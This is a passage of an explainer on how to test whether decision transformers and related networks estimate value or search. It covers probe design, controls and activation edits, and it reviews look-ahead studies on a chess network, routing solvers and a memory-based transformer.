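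Choi and colleagues excluded each attempt's own reward from its target. If four attempts at a question earned 1, 1, 0 and 0, the target for the first attempt was the average of the other three, or 1/3. Otherwise the probe could have looked accurate by judging whether that attempt was correct. The resulting estimates helped train the models. But the researchers supplied the estimates to the training algorithm themselves, so their results do not show that the models use the same information when generating text.

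### What a test on a decision transformer would need

A few keyword searches of preprints and the web in 2026 found no published value probe of a return-conditioned decision transformer. They could easily have missed an appendix, a thesis or a study that uses different terms. In the closest results, *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) measures how neatly a decision transformer's final activations separate into distinct factors, and *How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations in Decision Transformers* covers only embedding statistics.

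Unlike the Connect Four networks, a decision transformer receives the requested return as an input, so finding that return in its activations doesn't show that it estimates value. In recorded data, the return token is also the return that followed, and its average in each state is the state value. In the six-square grid, a probe that only copied this token would be exactly right at B, C and D and right on average at Start and A.

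Pairing each state with several requests while keeping the target the same removes this shortcut. Under the coin-flipping policy, moving right from Start is worth 2.5 and moving down is worth 3, whether the user asks for 1, 3 or 4. If a probe is trained on all three requests, the request doesn't help it predict these values. The requests should be returns that sometimes followed that state in the data, since an impossible request could put the network in a situation unlike those it was trained on. A real test would need many states, each with several possible returns.

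The earlier return tokens in the window are another complication. A simple solution is to use a network that receives only the latest one, since *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* argues that the earlier ones are theoretically unnecessary. With a standard network, the experimenter would have to shift all the return tokens together.

The probe's targets should be action values under the behaviour policy, including those of actions that the recorded agent rarely took. In a simulator, the experimenter can force each action, run the behaviour policy from there many times, and average the returns. In the earlier example, action L has a value of 0.1 and action R has a value of 0.5, but the recorded agent chose L 80 per cent of the time. States like this are the most informative, because a probe that reads only how often the agent chose each action would rank the two in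 the wrong order. If several agents produced the data, the experimenter would have to calculate values for each agent separately, because the history may reveal which one was playing.

The probe's results should then be compared with three baselines: a constant prediction, the same probe trained on the raw state, and the same probe trained on the activations of an untrained network. The first two would show how well value can be predicted without a network, and the third how well it can be predicted from a network that has learned nothing. The test states should be absent from the probe's training data, as they are in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, so that the probe cannot memorise their values.

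An especially important control is a cloned policy with the same architecture and data but no return input. If a probe works equally well on both networks, learning to imitate actions is enough to produce the readable information without the return input, though the decision transformer might still use that information. Another control could adapt the random rewards idea from Demircan and colleagues by shuffling the returns among training trajectories. This would leave the states and actions unchanged but remove the connection between actions and their outcomes.

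The last step would be to change the estimate inside the network by moving the activation along the probe's direction for R's value, then measure the logit difference between R and L. When returns can only be 0 or 1, the earlier formula predicts the result exactly. The table shows the prediction if the edit raises R's estimated value from 0.5 to 0.8 and changes nothing else.

| Requested return | Probability of R before | Probability of R after | Change in logit difference |
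|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.667 | +0.47 |
| 0 | 0.122 | 0.053 | −0.92 |

The same edit should make R more likely when the user asks for 1 and less likely when the user asks for 0. A direction that only encoded "choose R" would make R more likely in both cases. A reversal would therefore be strong evidence for a value mechanism, particularly if it appeared in many states and random edits of the same size did not produce it. With more than two possible returns, the mean return does not determine how the probability of R should change, so the experimenter would have to probe for the probabilities of individual returns and edit those.

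A failed edit would be harder to interpret. The network might encode a value estimate that it does not use, or the probe might have found a direction that is only correlated with the one the network uses. The edit could also come too late, after the layers that use the estimate, so the experimenter should repeat the edit at several depths.

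## Testing for search

To search, a network has to represent where its options lead and compare them before it acts. It can estimate how good each action is without representing what will happen next. A keyword search of preprints in 2026 found no look-ahead test on any return-conditioned model, though a single search could easily have missed one. The available evidence comes from networks that play chess, plan routes or find rewards in mazes, none of which were trained to condition on return.

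### What would count as search

Search would have to happen within a single forward pass, the computation that turns one input into one action. If it does, experimenters should be able to decode at least two continuations from the network's activations, including one the agent does not take, because representing only one continuation would be lookahead without search. Changing these representations should also change the current action in the expected way. For example, making one route look blocked should lead the agent to choose another.

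Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a similar test for text. They count an activation as part of a plan if it promotes a token that the model will write later, and if suppressing it changes the next token, removes the planned token and changes at least one token between them. One of their examples is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents both "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the second line, and that suppressing "rabbit" produces a line ending in "habit".

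Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, also ended its line with "habit", but none of its activations passed the test. Those that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The finished line therefore doesn't show whether a model planned the rhyme or improvised it.

### Search outside the network

A transformer can also be part of a system that searches. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer at about the same time as the decision transformer. The Trajectory Transformer learns to predict states, rewards and returns-to-go as well as actions. Bista likens it to a learned simulator plus a planner.

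The planner is beam search, an ordinary program that calls the network repeatedly. It samples possible next steps from the network and scores each sequence by adding its predicted rewards to the predicted return from the point where the sequence stops. It keeps and extends the sequences with the highest scores. The agent then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

In the six-square grid, suppose the network's predictions match the coin-flipping policy. After one step, moving right has a total of 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 and moving down has a total of 2 + 1 = 3. A beam that keeps only one sequence would discard the move right. A beam that keeps both would extend them by another step, and moving right twice would then have the best total, 0 + 3 + 1 = 4. This extra step changes the choice at Start from down to right.

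On nine robot datasets, the better version of the Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9, compared with 74.7 for the decision transformer. The difference was much larger on five datasets from three mazes, where an ant-like robot gets a reward only at the goal. For these mazes, Janner and colleagues replaced the network's return predictions with action values from implicit Q-learning, which learns by bootstrapping. The combined system averaged 84.0, compared with 63.2 for implicit Q-learning alone and 11.8 for the decision transformer.

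The decision transformer scored zero on four of the five datasets, so it evidently had no internal substitute for this combination of planning and learned values. But the mazes require recombining trajectories that earned no reward, so its failure may have come from the data rather than an inability to search.

The Trajectory Transformer also predicted 100 steps of a simulated humanoid's movement, and the prediction looked the same as the actual movement. Transformers can therefore learn to simulate an environment when the loss includes future states, which the standard decision transformer's loss does not.

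### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the external search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move in one forward pass. Each square of the board has its own token position, so an experimenter can change what the network represents about one square.

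The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has a single best line of play, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker version's output. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

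The third move's landing square was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from this square, the changed square and the first move's landing square, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised network.

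These experiments are strong evidence that Leela uses information about a future move to choose the current one. But Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the work to the fifth and seventh moves and reports evidence that Leela considers more than one branch. The importance of future squares varied greatly between groups of puzzles, and the seventh move seemed to be near the limit of how far Leela looks ahead.

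Even when a network looks ahead, the result may not determine its final choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network. A bad move is therefore weak evidence that a network failed to look ahead.

Jenner and colleagues studied a version of Leela that was trained by supervised learning on tree searches run by an earlier model. Its training targets already reflected a comparison of possible continuations, and it received no requested return. A decision transformer learns from the recorded behavior of agents that may not have planned.

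### Future stops in a routing network

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) compares three networks that can solve the travelling salesman problem, which means finding the shortest round trip through a set of points. All three build a route one stop at a time. LEHD was trained with supervised learning, and its six decoder layers run again at every step. AM and POMO were trained with reinforcement learning and do most of their computation once, before they choose the route.

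The researchers trained linear probes to predict which stop each network would choose several steps later. The table shows the probes' accuracy, in per cent, for LEHD's fifth decoder layer on problems with 100 points. One step ahead means the stop the network is about to choose.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 95.6 | 86.0 | 58.1 | 32.9 | 22.4 | 16.7 |
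| Next stop is not the nearest | 83.4 | 68.4 | 39.4 | 30.1 | 19.7 | 15.2 |

The lower row leaves out decisions where LEHD goes to the nearest unvisited point. Accuracy remains well above chance, so the probes do not depend only on that pattern. But this control covers only the next stop, so a probe could still do well two steps ahead by finding the point nearest to the likely next stop. For AM and POMO, accuracy fell sharply beyond the next stop.

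Askari and colleagues then tested whether LEHD uses this information. They forced the network to go to its second-choice stop and recorded the route it took from there. Then they returned to the original decision and edited the representations of the second to fifth stops on that route, using the directions their probes had found. They left the two immediate options unchanged. In the main experiment, they changed each edited vector by about a quarter of its length. LEHD's preference shifted towards its second choice, while random edits of the same size and edits to much later stops had little effect.

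This is closer to a test of search than patching a single line of play, because the edited stops belong to a route the network would not have taken. But it does not show that LEHD had represented that route before the edit. The researchers wrote the signal for "a stop coming soon" onto points near the second choice, and a network that favours moves towards such points would respond the same way without comparing complete routes.

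Moving the points themselves gave a similar result. When the researchers shortened the gaps between stops on the alternative route, LEHD's preference shifted towards it far more than POMO's did. A rule that favours dense clusters of points could also produce this shift. Since LEHD differs from the other two networks in both architecture and training, the comparison does not show which of these made it look ahead.

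### Computations stored in memory

The closest comparison with a small decision transformer is the model in *From Memories to Maps*. This transformer has three layers, like the locomotion models of Chen and colleagues, and had to act in unfamiliar environments. For each environment, it received a record of exploration, in which every token held a state, an action, the next state and the reward. It also received a query state, for which it had to predict the best action. The training target was always the optimal action, and the model was not given a requested return.

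One set of tasks used a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden reward. The other used mazes shaped like branching trees, with up to 127 states and a reward at the end of one branch. Random vectors represented the states, and the test environments used new ones, so the network could not rely on recognising places from training. In the grid, it performed almost as well as possible after seeing the reward once. In tests where the record showed only a roundabout path, it found the shortest route more than 60 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent by chance.

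The researchers looked for the value estimates that a model-free method would use. In the grid, linear probes could decode the value of the query state, but they worked better when value depended on straight-line distance to the reward than when it depended on the number of moves. This suggests that the probes were decoding a spatial map. In the tree mazes, the decoded values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide an agent through the maze.

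The researchers then looked for model-based planning, in which the network would trace a path from the query state to the reward. Memories near the query and near the reward had the most influence on the chosen action, while those in between had little. Blocking the query token's attention to intermediate states, one layer at a time, did not impair the choice. A six-layer version showed the same pattern of influence in the tree mazes.

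Instead, the network seems to do much of its computation in its memory tokens. As it processes the record of a grid, it arranges the states into a map. By the second layer, a probe can decode the query's position and the direction of the reward, and the network appears to output an action in that direction.

In the tree mazes, the best action in most states is to go back towards the root. Only the six states on the path from the root to the reward require a left or right turn. The network apparently links transitions backwards from the reward and marks the memories on this path. At the query, it checks for a marked memory of the current state and goes back towards the root if it finds none. The output was unaffected when the researchers let the query's last layer attend only to marked memories of the current state, but performance fell when they allowed only unmarked memories.

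*From Memories to Maps* concludes that the network uses neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. That conclusion depends on counting only the computation at the query token as planning. Linking transitions backwards from the reward is a way of finding a path, and the network does it before it receives the location where it must act. A search test that examines only a decision transformer's latest state token could therefore miss a plan stored at earlier positions in the window.

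### Why the results may not transfer

Depth limits how much search can fit into one forward pass. In Leela, the third move's landing square had its largest effects around layers 10 and 11. The standard decision transformers have only three or six layers, and Bloom's one-layer network could not simulate successive moves. A three-layer network could look three moves ahead by simulating one move per layer. It could look eight moves ahead if each layer doubled the distance by joining short stretches of a path into longer ones.

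The network also needs information about where its options lead. In *From Memories to Maps*, training records contained up to 200 transitions in the grid and 800 in the tree mazes, while standard decision transformers have windows of 20 to 50 steps. A short window is enough if the current state shows the whole environment, as a chessboard does. Otherwise, the network has to store the layout in its weights. If it always runs in the same environment, its weights can store the right moves instead of the layout.

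A high score in a familiar environment is poor evidence of search, because a fixed routine can perform almost as well as look-ahead on familiar tasks. POMO tends to go clockwise around the points, while LEHD adapts its route to them. On problems with 100 evenly distributed points, like those in training, POMO's routes were 0.85 per cent longer than optimal and LEHD's were 0.57 per cent longer. With 500 points, POMO's were 34.0 per cent longer and LEHD's were 1.6 per cent longer. MemoryDT also follows a fixed route when the requested return is high.

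A probe on a decision transformer can also predict future moves from patterns in the data. If the recorded agents always followed the same routes, the first move would be enough to predict the next five. The return token provides even more information. At Start in the six-square grid, a return-to-go of 4 means that the agent will pass through A and B, 3 means C and D, and 1 means A and D. A probe could therefore decode the whole route from a network that had only copied the request. To count as evidence of search, the probe would have to outperform one trained on the raw state and request, the same kind of control used for value probes.

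None of this rules out search. The ideal policy depends on how often the requested return follows each action, which in a new maze depends on where the action leads. If training included many different mazes, a network that could compute the consequences of its moves would have a lower loss than one that had memorised routes.

### A blocked-path test

A suitable test would use mazes whose full layout is visible in the state. From the starting square, a west exit leads to a nearby reward of 1, while north and east exits lead through separate long corridors to a reward of 5. The episode ends when the agent collects either reward or reaches a time limit, and steps carry no penalty. The agent should go west when asked for a return of 1, and north or east when asked for 5.

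Suppose the recorded agents chose each exit equally often. With both corridors open, 60 per cent of those that went north and 20 per cent of those that went east collected the reward of 5. When asked for 5, the ideal policy goes north with probability 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. The experimenter then places a wall far along the north corridor. With the wall in place, only 2 per cent of the agents that went north turned back in time to collect the reward by the other route. The probability of going north falls to 0.02/0.22, or 0.09, and the logit difference between north and east falls from 1.10 to −2.30.

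Any network that fits the data well will make this switch when the wall is in a familiar place. The wall should therefore be in a place where no training maze had one, and far enough from the start that a rule based only on the square ahead cannot detect it. The table shows the behavior expected from each mechanism on a request for 5.

| Mechanism | First move with the wall in a new place | What should change that move |
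|---|---|---|
| Search | East | Changing how the network represents squares further along a corridor |
| Value mechanism | East if its estimates take account of the new wall, otherwise north | Changing the estimated returns for north and east |
| Trajectory lookup | The move in the most similar recorded trajectories, probably north | Removing those trajectories and retraining |
| Return-dependent rule | North, unless the rule covers walls in that place | Changing the state feature in the rule |

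A value estimate that generalises to new walls would also send the agent east, so going east doesn't prove that the agent searches. Two controls would rule out cruder explanations. If the wall is in a dead end, the agent should still go north, whereas a network that avoids any corridor near an unfamiliar wall might turn away. If asked for a return of 1, the agent should go west wherever the wall is.

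The internal part of the test would be easier if each square had its own token, as in Leela. A standard decision transformer compresses the whole state into one token, which makes it hard to alter a single square's representation. With separate tokens, the experimenter could run the network with and without the wall, then copy activations between the runs. Copying the wall square's activations at the first layer would only be equivalent to changing the maze. Copying later activations from other squares along the corridor would be more informative, because those may encode that the path no longer reaches the reward. If the network searches, copying them should change its choice from north to east on a request for 5 and have no effect on a request for 1.

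A last intervention would distinguish search from looking ahead along one route. With both corridors open, the experimenter edits the network's internal state to represent the east corridor as blocked. The agent was already likely to go north, so its move should stay the same. But if a return of 5 now follows the move east only 2 per cent of the time, the logit difference in favour of north should rise from 1.10 to 3.40. If the network represented only the route the agent was going to take, the logit difference would not change.
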